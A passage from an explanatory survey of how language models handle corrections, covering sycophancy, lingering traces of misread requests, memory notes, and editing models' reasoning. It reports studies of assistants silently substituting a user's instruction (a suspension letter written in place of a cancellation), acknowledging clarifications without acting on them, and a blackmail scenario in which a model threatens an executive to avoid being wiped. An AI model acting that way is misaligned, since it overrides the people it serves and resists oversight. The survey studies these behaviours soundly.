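On the solvable problems, DeepSeek was right 19 times as often as it was wrong, but its ratio *g*/*b* was only about 1.4 to 2.3. A user would therefore have to be roughly 8 to 13 times as likely to challenge a wrong answer as a right one before her challenges improved its accuracy. Claude had a higher ratio, about 6 to 14, but was right 49 times as often as it was wrong, so its user would still have to be about 3.5 to 8 times as likely to challenge a wrong answer as a right one. Asking "Are you sure?" after every answer would have slightly lowered the accuracy even of Claude and GPT-4o.

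Tran's results suggest that a model can accept right corrections and still resist most false ones, although DeepSeek and GPT-4o appear to trade one against the other. When the user said that the model was wrong and stated an answer, Qwen2.5-7B adopted the right answer for 80% of its errors and gave up 25% of its right answers for a false one. Microsoft's Phi-4 adopted the right answer for roughly 83% of its errors but gave up only about 6% of its right answers. When the user stated an answer without saying that the model was wrong, Qwen hardly distinguished right answers from false ones, correcting 70% of its errors and losing 65% of its right answers.

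Phi-4 also rarely changed a wrong answer in Lachenmaier and colleagues' experiment, where nobody offered it the right one. The two results would be consistent if Phi-4 is unaffected by doubt alone but responds to an answer it can identify as right. However, on the unsolvable problems, it had correctly declined to give a number in 45% of cases, and the suggestion of 36 led it to abandon 23% of those correct responses.

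To be selective, a system needs a way to tell true corrections from false ones without relying on the user's word. Tran tried a filter that passed retrieved text to the model only if it contained the right answer. With Llama-3-8B, the filter cut the rate of harm on trivia questions from 17.9% to 3.8% and kept most of the repairs. But this filter required the answer key, and a version that instead checked the text against the model's own answer repaired only 2–12% of the errors.

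## Changing what a request means after the model has begun

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to polish a memo for "tomorrow's review". The model interprets the review as a board meeting and writes an upbeat, strategic memo. The user then explains that the memo is for an engineering postmortem, a meeting about why a rollout failed. The model accepts the correction and adds causes and remedies, but the new draft still plays down the failure and describes the operational details vaguely, as a memo for a board might.

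*Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this invented example to introduce a problem with semantic redirection. The user has changed what the request means without pointing to a wrong sentence, so the model must work out what else should change. One new answer repairs an error in a trivia test, but a single misreading has affected the memo's tone, emphasis and choice of details, so the model can act on the correction and still repair only part of the text.

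### What a clarification should do

Lin and colleagues treat the conversation as a problem of inference. While a request is ambiguous, the model should regard several readings as possible. A clarification should then change their probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence:

P(reading | conversation, clarification) ∝ P(clarification | reading, conversation) × P(reading | conversation)

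The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the products for the different readings have to be scaled to add up to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the board reading starts at 90% and the engineering reading at 10%. A user who meant a board meeting would say that the memo was for engineers perhaps once in 1,000 times, while a user who meant the engineering meeting might say so half the time. The products are 0.0009 and 0.05, so the board reading falls from 90% to about 2%, as even a strong first impression should after an explicit clarification.

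Lin and colleagues use the term "early posterior collapse" for cases where the model behaves as if it had settled on one reading too soon, and the clarification fails to remove that reading. They inferred the probabilities inside the model from residue, meaning traces of the rejected reading in the final output, and did not measure them directly. This inference is loose, because a model might have the right reading and still reuse sentences from the old draft.

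A language model judge scored the residue by checking the wording, meaning and structure of each answer for traces of the first interpretation. For example, a piece of writing might keep the tone meant for the first audience, or a program might keep a function designed for the first interpretation. A score of zero means no trace, and higher scores mean more. When the models simply had the whole conversation in their context, the average score was 0.177, and 1.2% of answers scored 2 or more. If the judge gave only whole numbers, at most about 18% of answers contained any residue, so the first interpretation usually disappeared.

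### What the experiments found

The main dataset contained 290 generated tasks in writing, planning and coding. Each began with an ambiguous request that a later message clarified. Lin and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, giving the models the same information in different orders. The table shows how often the final answer met the clarified request.

| Order of information | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
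|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 54.2% | 62.3% |
| Clarification first | 50.0% | 55.4% |
| Ambiguous request first | 42.8% | 45.7% |

Starting with the ambiguous request rather than the clarification lowered success by 7 to 10 percentage points. However, both models failed many tasks even when given all the information at once, so most of their failures had other causes. Residue also did not rise consistently in both models when the ambiguous request came first, which weakens the proposed explanation for the order effect.

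The results also depended on the kind of task. In the next table, the success and residue figures come from conversations that began with the ambiguous request. The last two columns come from a separate test of whether the models acknowledged the clarification in words and whether they changed their output to fit it.

| Task | Success | Average residue | Acknowledged | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
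| Writing | 69.3% | 0.125 | 84.0% | 94.3% |
| Planning | 37.5% | 0.141 | 96.4% | 93.3% |
| Coding | 24.4% | 0.256 | 93.5% | 86.4% |

Code had about twice as much residue as writing. Lin and colleagues suggest that early assumptions become part of a program's structure, such as its interfaces and data formats, where a local edit can't remove them. That is plausible, since changing a data format affects every function that uses it, whereas a writer can change the tone of one paragraph without touching the next. The low success rate in coding is weaker evidence, because the coding tasks may have been harder.

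In coding, the models acknowledged the clarification in 93.5% of cases but revised their output in only 86.4%, so in at least 7% of cases they acknowledged it without acting on it. In writing, they revised more often than they acknowledged, and often made the change without mentioning it. A user can't reliably tell whether the model has made the change by whether it says "You're right, I'll fix that."

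These results need to be replicated, since both models date from 2025 and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also the judge and so assessed its own answers. Residue in the structure of a program is especially hard for any judge to spot. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that recency bias, a tendency to give too much weight to the latest message, could explain part of the order effect. A model with this bias might follow the clarification but neglect the rest of the original task.

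### From missing details to changed tasks

The wider problem was already known. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per message. For example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and two melt every 15 minutes.

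Across 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance fell by an average of 39%. The paper's introduction describes a smaller fall, from 90% to 65%. The models tended to guess the missing details, offer a full solution too early and then rely on it too much. But the simulated user only added information. The experiment therefore shows that models recover badly from their own premature guesses, which is a broader failure than ignoring an explicit correction.

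A year later, *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested newer models on two kinds of change. The user either revises a detail, such as narrowing a restaurant search from New York to Brooklyn, or switches to a related task, such as booking a table after finding the restaurant. The table shows the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT 5.5 when each conversation contained two changes of the same kind.

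| Test | Complete request at once | Two details revised | Two switches of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 99.0% | 97.0% | 87.5% |
| Database queries | 80% | 77% | 65% |
| Web research | 65% | 61% | 62% |
| Software repair | 86% | 90% | 82% |

GPT 5.5 handled revised details well, but its scores fell by 11.5 points in mathematics and 15 in database queries when the task changed. The differences in the other two tests are small enough to be due to chance, since those tests contained only 100 and 50 problems.

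The memo falls between these two kinds of change. The user revises only one detail, the audience, but nearly everything in the text depends on it. Tack and colleagues scored only whether the final answer was right, so their scoring would not detect a memo with the right facts in the wrong tone. Their results suggest that newer models handle simple revisions much better than Lin and colleagues' figures imply, but do not show whether those models leave less residue.

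Part of the difficulty is keeping track of what the user now wants. When Tack and colleagues asked the older GPT 5.1 to state the user's current aim in mathematics conversations, it was right 96% of the time after two revised details and 82% after two task switches. Restating everything the user currently wanted in each message raised GPT 5.5's accuracy on database queries with task switches from 65% to 75%. That was five points below its accuracy with a complete request, though the gap is uncertain because there were only 100 questions.

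### When the old text invites repetition

Residue may also occur because the old draft stays in the context. Language models tend to continue patterns in their context, so a rejected draft may lead to more text like it. Jiang and colleagues saw solver models return to rejected answers but did not establish why.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, isolated this effect in six very small language models that used software tools. To use a tool, the model writes a command, which a program runs. If the command fails, the program normally adds the command and an error message to the context, and the model tries again. Gumaan measured how likely each model was to write the failed command before and after this addition. Among four candidate commands, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

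The record of a failure contains both the text of the command and the information that it failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan created a third version of the context, in which the command appeared with a neutral reply that did not say whether it had worked. The calculation uses the logarithm of the probability of writing the failed command again, so that the effects add up:

- copying effect = value with the neutral reply − value before the command
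- effect of meaning = value with the error message − value with the neutral reply

For the largest model, the copying effect was 11.67 and the effect of meaning was 2.24, for a total rise of 13.91. Across all six models, copying accounted for 83% of the rise. The error message made repetition slightly more likely in these tests, perhaps because it repeated the name of the tool and the faulty input. In a separate test on repairing programs, error messages made repetition slightly less likely, but the copying effect was still much larger. The correct command shared most of its text with the failed one, so it also became more likely, but by a smaller amount.

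The models had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than leading models have. Within each family, the larger model had a weaker tendency to repeat. Word-for-word repetition was common in the three SmolLM2 models, rare in one of the others and absent in the remaining two. The results therefore show that a correction can backfire through copying, but they do not show that copying caused the residue in Gemini's answers.

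*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) replayed 2,973 conversations with five larger models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, keeping the user's messages but replacing each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". The final answers improved by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. The shorter context did not explain the gain, because repeating "Acknowledged" to match the original length gave almost the same result in a smaller sample. A model's earlier replies can therefore make its later ones worse, though the average effect was small.

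### Telling the model to start again

Lin and colleagues tested a *rollback* instruction, which told the model to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild the answer from the clarified request. The success rate rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and average residue fell from 0.100 to zero. They report a total of 200 trials for their supplementary experiments but no sample size for each condition. The percentages would fit 7 and 11 successes in 40 conversations per condition, and chance could easily produce that difference.

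They also compared four ways of handling the ambiguous request in the first place.

| Policy | Committed to a wrong reading | Average residue |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 40.0% | 1.20 |
| List assumptions, then answer | 27.3% | 0.82 |
| Ask first | 0% | 0.40 |
| Two phases: resolve the ambiguity, then write from the clarified request | 0% | 0 |

The two-phase policy did best, but these groups were probably tiny, since a figure like 27.3% would fit 3 conversations out of 11. Every request in the test was also ambiguous, so the experiment can't show how often the policy would annoy users with needless questions. The approach is still appealing because, if the model asks before it writes, there is no mistaken draft to fix.

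A rollback instruction is still a correction in words, and the model may not follow it. In Gumaan's experiment, telling the model not to repeat failed commands barely changed the probability that it would repeat them. The two studies' results may differ because of the size of the models. They may also differ because Lin and colleagues told the model what to build from, while Gumaan only told it what to avoid, but neither study tested this.

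### Removing the mistaken text

Another option is to remove the old text from the context instead of asking the model to disregard it. Gumaan tried several versions of this with one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 24 tasks. The table shows how many of the model's failed commands exactly repeated an earlier failure, and how many tasks it completed.

| After a command fails | Exact repeats | Tasks completed |
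|---|---|---|
| Keep the command and error message | 31% | 42% |
| Keep both and add "do not repeat" | 24% | 58% |
| Replace the command with a short description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
| Delete the whole attempt | 80% | 33% |
| Keep both but block exact repeats | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the whole attempt was the worst option by far, because the model always chose its most probable next words and so made the same mistake when given the same context. Blocking exact repeats reduced repetition but did not increase the number of completed tasks. The "do not repeat" instruction did increase completions, although the fall in repetition was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Gumaan does not claim to know why. Either way, a model that avoids an old error may still be unable to produce a better answer.

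Deleting the first draft of the memo should therefore help only if the clarification stays. If both are deleted, the request for "tomorrow's review" is ambiguous again, and the model may again write for a board.

Removing text selectively requires knowing which part caused the problem. Li and colleagues chose 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than it did when given a complete request. They replaced one earlier reply at a time with "Acknowledged" and had the model regenerate everything after it. At least one replacement improved the result in 63.7% of the conversations, but they tried about six per conversation and most made no difference. A user who picked a reply at random would improve the result much less often.

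### Finding the mistaken turn

*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) presents a method called LOCI for finding the likely mistake. In the paper's example, a user booking a flight says "Not before 6 p.m.", but the assistant records that she wants to leave before 6 p.m. This excludes every flight she would accept, so she will reject whatever the assistant proposes. Her rejection shows that something is wrong, but not which recorded requirement caused it.

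LOCI works backwards from the rejection:

1. It lists every flight that the user might want, apart from the one she rejected.
2. For each flight, it works out which recorded requirements would have to be wrong if that were the one she wanted.
3. It gives each flight a probability, which is generally lower the more requirements the flight contradicts.
4. It scores each requirement by adding up the probabilities of the flights that the requirement excludes.

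If flights after 6 p.m. have a combined probability of 80%, for instance, the mistaken time requirement scores 0.8. LOCI deletes requirements with high scores, prompts the user to confirm those with medium scores, and keeps those with low scores. It can find several errors at once because a single flight may contradict more than one requirement.

Morosini and colleagues tested LOCI in a guessing game similar to Twenty Questions, with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as both the assistant and the simulated user. After a first wrong guess, LOCI needed an average of 8.1 further interactions to reach the right answer. The best alternative, which checked the assistant's most recent inference first, needed 20.2, and starting from scratch needed 41.8. Across the four subjects in the game, LOCI needed 46–79% fewer interactions than the best alternative.

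LOCI's advantage over starting again was smaller in dialogues about practical requests, such as finding a hotel, where it needed 2.6 interactions rather than 3.2. Lost information was easy to recover because the assistant could ask directly for a price or an area. Simply deleting every suspect requirement worked better than LOCI's mixture of deleting and asking.

Asking the model to find its own mistake worked less well. When Llama ranked its earlier inferences by how likely they were to need repair, recovery took considerably longer than with LOCI's ranking, which shortened recovery by 41% on average. Morosini and colleagues suggest that the original misunderstanding may also distort the model's diagnosis, and they recommend using a separate program for repair.

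LOCI needs a complete list of the things the user might want, which is feasible for flights but hard for a memo. It also assumes that her aim stays the same. If she changes her mind, it may treat an earlier requirement as a misunderstanding, even though the requirement was right when she stated it. In the tests, the answers to its confirmation questions were always reliable, but real users' answers may not be.

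A user who already knows which message caused the misunderstanding can edit it herself. *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) describes a design for this. In its example, a user asks about a country's economic output in 2021, then changes the year to 2022 in her original question, and the system updates all the later replies. The old year is then no longer in the context to conflict with the new one. The model must still rewrite the later replies correctly, and the example does not measure how often it would.

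With an ordinary chatbot, the user can get much the same effect by opening a new chat and stating the complete, clarified request. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the success rate was 11 to 17 percentage points higher when the model received the complete request at once than when an ambiguous request was clarified later. But the user has to repeat anything useful from the old chat, and a chatbot that carries notes between chats may return to its first interpretation of the request.

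## Corrections that must overcome stored notes and past conversations

An assistant with memory writes notes about the user during or shortly after a chat and saves them as files. The next chat doesn't include the earlier conversation, but the program can add the notes to the model's context as background for its answers.

A correction therefore has to change both the current chat and the stored notes. Suppose a user mentions that she has moved from Leeds to York. The assistant agrees and uses York for the rest of the chat, because the correction is in its context. But the note that lists her city as Leeds is in a separate file, and agreeing with her does not change it. Unless the assistant also rewrites the file, the next chat will start from Leeds again. The old address may be in several files, such as a user profile, a general memory file and a saved procedure for ordering deliveries.

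### When an assistant saves a mistaken claim

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the Personal Agent Sycophancy Benchmark to measure how saved claims affect later chats. In one task, a user insists that throwing belongings away is never right and describes a keep-everything method called Sentimental Archiving. The assistant records this as the user's preference. In a new chat, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client without mentioning the method, but the assistant still tells the client to catalogue every item.

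Each task has a first chat of five messages and a second chat of three questions. The researchers erase the conversation between the chats, so only the files the assistant chose to write carry over. They made 1,600 tasks from 100 claims by varying how the user phrased each claim and when she brought it up. They ran the tasks on sixteen models in two agent frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, which are programs that give a model its tools and files.

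A language model judged whether the later answers agreed with the claim, used it in their reasoning, treated it as fact or stretched it beyond its original scope. A run failed on one of these four measures if any of its three answers did, and the failure rate is the average across the four. This rate was 68.1% when the assistant had saved the claim and 35.6% when it had not. Both rates are approximate, because the judge's scores were within one point of human raters' scores on a five-point scale for only 88% of answers, and one point can be the difference between passing and failing.

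The 35.6% cannot come from memory, since those runs had no note of the claim. Some of the later questions are worded in a way that favours the user's view, and the model may give an answer that fits that view even without a note.

The notes may not account for the whole 32.5-point difference, because the assistants themselves chose which claims to save. A model that readily agrees with users may be more likely both to save a claim and to favour it later. The difference shrank to 28.4 points when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task, and it was 25.3 among runs with the same model and framework. The notes probably account for most of the gap, but establishing how much would require an experiment that planted or removed them at random.

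The user's phrasing strongly affected what the assistants saved. Hermes-Agent saved 23% of claims when the user presented them as passing opinions and 74% of the same claims when she presented them as notes she had written. OpenClaw saved 7% of the opinions and 77% of the claims phrased as procedures for future tasks.

Assistants also changed claims as they wrote them down. In 38.8% of runs, they gave the claim more authority than the user had, for example by turning an opinion into a settled fact about her. In 25.0%, they left out that the claim came from the user. Assistants sided with a claim in later answers most often after they had given it more authority in their notes.

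Saved claims also affected answers on unrelated subjects. One task pairs a user's belief that capitalism causes procrastination with a later request for help with a journal entry about an unused set of watercolours. In tasks like this, the failure rate was 43.4% with a saved claim and 17.8% without one.

### Retracting the claim, editing the note or preventing the save

Mao and colleagues tested four remedies on one model, MiniMax-M3, and applied three of them between the first and second chats. The table shows the failure rates on later questions about the same subject as the claim, after two correction messages.

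| Remedy | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| The user takes back the claim in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| The user asks the assistant to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| The assistant is to treat every note as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

Editing the note worked better than retracting the claim, but it lowered failure by only about six percentage points. The main reason is that most of the failures did not depend on a note. Over all the tasks, MiniMax-M3 saved the claim in only 23% of runs. The overall failure rate combines the runs with and without a saved claim:

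overall failure = share saved × failure with a note + share not saved × failure without a note

With Hermes-Agent, 35.3% of all runs failed, compared with 30.0% of runs without a note. Since 22.8% of runs had a note, about 53% of those must have failed. If a perfect edit made every run behave like one without a note, overall failure would fall by only 5.3 points with Hermes-Agent and 3.9 points with OpenClaw. Editing lowered the overall rates by 5.4 and 5.6 points, about as much as anyone could have expected.

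Oddly, failure fell below the rate for runs without a note even though about three-quarters of the saved claims stayed in the notes. One possible explanation is that the assistant often added the correction beside the old claim instead of deleting it. A file that records that the user no longer believes something still contains the claim. Such a note could also improve answers in runs where the assistant had saved nothing at first, which would explain the lower failure rate. The experiment did not separate these effects.

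Telling the assistant to distrust every note gave the lowest failure rates, but the instruction also applies to true notes. An assistant that doubts a note containing a mistaken belief about decluttering may also doubt one that records a real allergy. The benchmark does not measure how much useful information the assistant loses, so it can't show whether the assistant distrusts false notes selectively or just ignores its memory.

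The fourth remedy acts before the assistant writes anything. A strong instruction not to save the claim cut the save rate from 22.8% to 14.2% with Hermes-Agent and from 23.6% to 13.9% with OpenClaw. Overall failure fell to 29.3% and 29.9%, about the same as after two messages of editing. A weak warning helped much less, leaving failure at 33.6% and 34.3%. With prevention, the user doesn't have to find the note later, but someone has to know in advance which claims the assistant shouldn't save.

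Newer models generally do much better on the benchmark. With Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for its successor, GPT-6 Sol. With OpenClaw, it fell from 76.2% for MiniMax-M2.7 to 36.5% for MiniMax-M3. GLM-5.3 was an exception, doing slightly worse than GLM-5.1 with OpenClaw.

Across four families of models, the latest models failed in 40.8% of runs with a saved claim and 16.8% of runs without one, compared with 75.9% and 47.3% for their predecessors. The difference shrank slightly, from 28.6 to 24.0 percentage points, and the newer models also save such claims less often. A saved claim now multiplies the failure rate by 2.4 instead of 1.6, mainly because the newer models fail less often without one.

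### Why a note should keep the source

Sometimes the user knows that a saved conclusion is wrong but doesn't know the right one. Whether she can correct it depends on what else the note contains. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, tested this with problems such as the cost of seven notebooks at $4 each and nine pens at $2 each. The right total is $46, but a planted remark that the pens cost $27 leads the model to answer $55.

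In a new session, the model receives only a short note and a correction stating that the pens subtotal is wrong. If the note lists the items and prices, the model can calculate 7 × 4 + 9 × 2 = 46. If the note gives only the $55 total, the model doesn't have the calculation it needs to correct.

Kwon compared the two kinds of note on 32 arithmetic problems. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, recovered the right total in 99% of trials when the notes kept the items and dropped the wrong conclusion, but never when the notes had lost the items. Adding neutral text to the notes without items did not help, so their length was not the problem. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, also recovered every total from the notes with items and none from the notes without them.

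Kwon acknowledges that, almost by definition, nobody can redo a sum without the numbers, so how the models responded without them is more informative than their failure to redo it. When the note was empty, Llama and Grok 4.3 declined to answer every time. When the note contained the wrong total, Llama gave a wrong answer in 17% of trials and Grok in 57%, even though the correction had told them where the error was. For these models, deleting a bad note would have been safer than keeping it and trying to correct it.

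Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic declined to answer in both cases when the interface allowed it. When Kwon required a number in the answer field, as many software tools do, the models gave the old wrong total in 72–100% of trials. When the note was empty and they were still required to give a number, they made one up, but it was never the old total.

A user who knows the right total can supply it, and Tran's trivia experiments suggest that supplying the right answer is usually the most effective correction. In Kwon's test, this worked every time for Llama and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Claude Opus 4.8 adopted the supplied total in only 22% of 32 trials. It declined to answer in the rest, perhaps because it could not check the figure. Keeping the source also lets the user correct the model when she knows only where the error is.

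Real memory software often loses the source, though how often depends on the software and on the model that writes the notes. Kwon tested a running summary from LangChain, a widely used toolkit. When Llama wrote the summaries, later corrections recovered 38% of the totals. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote them and Llama still read them, the figure rose to 88%, because the stronger model's summaries kept the items. Using a stronger model did not solve the problem in Mem0, a system that extracts separate facts from conversations, because Mem0 buried the original figures among dozens of numbers it had generated itself.

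Keeping only part of the source can create a new error. When the list was too long for the note and some items dropped out, Claude Opus 4.8 added up the rest and presented the result as the full total in all 96 trials. With an added line stating how many of the original items remained, Claude either flagged the gap or declined to answer in 94 of 96 trials. The same line had little effect on Llama, which flagged the gap in only six.

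Most of these tests used artificial problems with a short list of inputs and one right answer. The result also held in real dialogues about bookings, where Opus recovered 97% of the booking times users had originally requested when the note kept the user's own words, and none when it kept only a wrong confirmation. An opinion about decluttering has no such list of inputs. The nearest equivalent is a record of who said it and how firmly, which assistants often dropped in Mao and colleagues' benchmark. Keeping this record could plausibly make opinions easier to correct, but neither study tested that directly.

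### Notes that the assistant keeps rewriting

An agent on a long task may rewrite its notes after every step, using the old notes and the latest observation. An error in one version can then pass into all the later ones. Kwon planted a wrong subtotal at the start of an eight-step shopping list. When the notes kept only conclusions, about seven of the eight running totals were wrong, and a correction at the end never fixed the final total. The models made no mistakes without the planted error, so rewriting alone did not cause the failures. When the notes also kept the items, a correction worked in about 70% of four-step lists but in none of the eight-step lists, because the items no longer fitted in the notes.

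A corrected note can also become wrong again. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) traces a run in which an agent stood in a kitchen with an empty metal pot, but its notes listed its location as the bathroom and recorded an unknown substance in the pot. The next observation contradicted both claims, but the agent corrected only the location. Later the location became wrong again, although the agent had not moved. The claim about the pot remained through several more observations of an empty pot, then became vague and disappeared without being corrected. The researchers chose this run after the fact, so it illustrates how such errors can develop, but not how common they are.

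### When the past outweighs the latest instruction

Accurate records can also cause problems if the user has changed her mind. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) describes assistants that use what they have learned about a user to resist or alter her current requests. This is in a sense the reverse of sycophancy, since the model gives the user's earlier views too much weight relative to her present ones.

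Yang tested six models, each in 45 conversations with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee, Alex, four months earlier. After ten rounds, the executive reversed course without giving a reason. If the conversation had supported the removal, he asked for an email offering Alex the job back. If it had moved towards regretting the removal, he asked for an announcement that ruled out Alex's return.

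| Model | Wrote the requested text | Texts with changes nobody asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 45 | 3 of 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 of 45 | 9 of 26 |
| GLM-5 | 34 of 45 | 13 of 34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 of 45 | 29 of 44 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 44 of 45 | 8 of 44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45 of 45 | 9 of 45 |

The earlier conversation clearly made the difference. When Yang sent the same requests with no history, the five models in that comparison wrote all 130 texts. (Gemini was no longer available.)

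Some of this resistance is reasonable. Claude failed to deliver the text 41 times, but it refused outright in only three of those cases. In the other 38, it asked the executive to explain or reconsider before it would write anything, as a good adviser might after such a sudden reversal. Yang did not test what the models would do once the user explained. Most of DeepSeek's changes added an apology or softer wording without altering the decision. But a model can give its opinion without withholding the work. GPT-5.5 wrote every text, and when the executive then asked for its view, it gave one based on the earlier discussion in all 45 conversations.

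A second scenario produced more serious changes. A founder talked through a plan to take her company public, decided to keep it private, and asked for an email telling the board. Only nine of 90 responses contained that email. Another 45 withheld it, and 36 contained an email announcing something else, such as a pause or a delay. Because this was one scripted situation and Yang did not report a comparison without history, the 36 cases don't show how often assistants do this in ordinary use.

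Each scenario took place within a single long conversation. Yang considers it plausible that notes carried between sessions would have the same effect, but has not tested this.

### A letter that went out but did not cancel

Yang ran a trial with 360 participants to find out what people do when an assistant replaces their decision with a different one. The participants managed a fictional $10,000 investment in a start-up and worked with an assistant on a letter recommending the start-up to other investors. When the lead investor then pulled out $6,000, the participants chose to withdraw completely and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter.

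Yang scripted all the assistant's replies and randomly assigned each participant to one of six groups. In the substitution group, the assistant presented a letter that suspended the investment and kept it pending, without indicating the change.

| Assistant's scripted response | People | Sent a letter | Sent a cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the cancellation | 60 | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Questions the decision, citing the person's earlier reasons | 62 | 46.8% | 46.8% |
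| Questions the decision without citing them | 60 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Asks whether the person wants its view first | 61 | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| Openly resists | 57 | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Writes a suspension instead | 60 | 86.7% | 11.7% |

Someone who counted only the letters sent would conclude that the substituting assistant worked almost as well as the obedient one. That count omits whether the letter matched the instruction:

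P(instruction carried out) = P(letter sent) × P(letter matches the instruction, if sent)

For the obedient assistant, this is 0.883 × 1 = 0.883, and for the substituting one, it is 0.867 × 0.135 = 0.117. The share of people who sent a letter hardly changed, so almost all of the failure came from the drop in the share of letters that were cancellations, which a record of completed tasks doesn't show. When the assistant resisted openly, fewer people sent a letter, but every letter they sent was a cancellation.

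The participants' impressions did little to reveal the substitution either. On a seven-point scale, they rated how much the assistant had questioned their decision at 2.57 on average when it substituted the letter and 2.52 when it obeyed. The other four groups gave average ratings between 4.02 and 5.00.

It is less clear how many people got a result they did not want. Of the 45 who sent the suspension letter, 34 later gave suspension as their final intention, and 11 still wanted to cancel. The 34 may have noticed the change and welcomed it, or adjusted their view to fit what they had already sent. Many people were evidently unsure about withdrawing, since 43.3% of the group with the obedient assistant also ended up preferring suspension.

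The fall from 88.3% to 11.7% measures what people do once an assistant has made the substitution. It does not measure how often real products make one, because Yang assigned the substitution. Participants also could not edit the letter themselves and could only send it, hold it or ask for changes, which made the error harder to repair than it might be elsewhere.

Asking for changes worked only when the participant identified the problem. A participant who pointed out that the letter should announce a withdrawal received a proper cancellation, while one who asked for a different tone received a tidier suspension letter. Yang recommends that assistants tell the user about any important departure from her instructions, separately from the document, and get her approval, so that she does not have to find it by reading closely. The trial did not test this, but even a polite interruption may discourage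 some users from sending a letter, since nearly 40% of the group whose assistant asked permission to give its view never sent one.

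## Changing a model's reasoning, internal states or stored facts directly

Instead of telling a language model that it is wrong, someone with enough access can edit the reasoning it writes before it answers, alter the numbers it computes while producing the answer, or change its weights, the numbers it learned in training. These changes can be made even if the model would have rejected a correction in conversation. But the model still generates the output after the change, and it may return to its original behavior. Direct intervention worked better than instructions in the studies that compared them, but researchers first had to find out where to intervene and how strongly.

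### Sentences inserted into the reasoning

Many models write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each new word depends on the text before it, so changing a step should change what follows. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Thought Branches* with a blackmail scenario. The model plays Alex, an assistant that reads a company's email and learns that Kyle, the technology chief, is having an affair and will wipe Alex at 5 p.m. In some runs, the model threatens to expose him. To try to prevent this, the researchers inserted sentences into the model's reasoning, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern.

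They measured the effects by *resampling*. This means cutting the reasoning at some point, keeping everything before the cut, and having the model write the rest many times. The continuations differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. The share that ends in blackmail shows how likely blackmail is from that point, which a single run cannot show. In its simplest form, the effect of a sentence is a difference between two such shares:

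effect = P(blackmail | reasoning including the sentence) − P(blackmail | reasoning just before it)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 continuations starting just before the sentence end in blackmail, compared with 45 of 100 starting just after it. The sentence then lowers the probability of blackmail by 15 percentage points.

Resampling can also supply the sentences to insert. The researchers had the model generate many candidates for its next sentence and kept those that expressed, for instance, doubt. These resampled sentences had large effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Sentences that were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model's reasoning in another run had almost no effect on the final decision.

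The difference was much smaller in the lines just after the insertion. In the blackmail scenario, the model carried on as before after 24.5% of handwritten sentences and 11.4% of resampled ones, but it changed its plan after about two-thirds of each kind. The new plan was not always better. In one run, the model was considering the passcode that Kyle needed for the wipe when the researchers inserted "But wait, is this really the right approach?" The model then turned to using Kyle's affair to have him removed.

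Macar and colleagues think handwritten sentences fail because the model was unlikely to write them at that point. They don't fit the surrounding reasoning, so the model ignores or soon overwrites them. Resampled sentences may also work better because they are more specific. For example, "However, that's speculative" responds to the idea just before it.

Resampling limits an overseer to sentences that the model might have written itself. It also currently takes too much computing for live monitoring. Its advantage over handwritten sentences may not hold for every kind of task. In mathematics problems, the model carried on unchanged after only 9.2% of handwritten sentences, compared with 32.3% of resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on their context.

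### Deleting a step

Deleting a sentence from a model's reasoning may not remove the idea, because the model can write it again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore counted how many rounds of resampling it took for an idea to stop reappearing. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds. A reviewer might well delete these alarming statements first, but their absence hardly changed the final decision. Sentences that set out the plan had more influence.

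Sometimes no single sentence in a model's reasoning causes its wrong answer. In another test, a model answered multiple-choice questions after a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong option. The researchers chose 40 cases in which the model picked that option without mentioning the hint. They then copied its reasoning, a sentence at a time, into a prompt without the hint. The more they copied, the more often the model chose the wrong option, and the rise was usually gradual. Removing a misleading hint therefore does not undo its influence on reasoning already written.

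### Editing a worked solution

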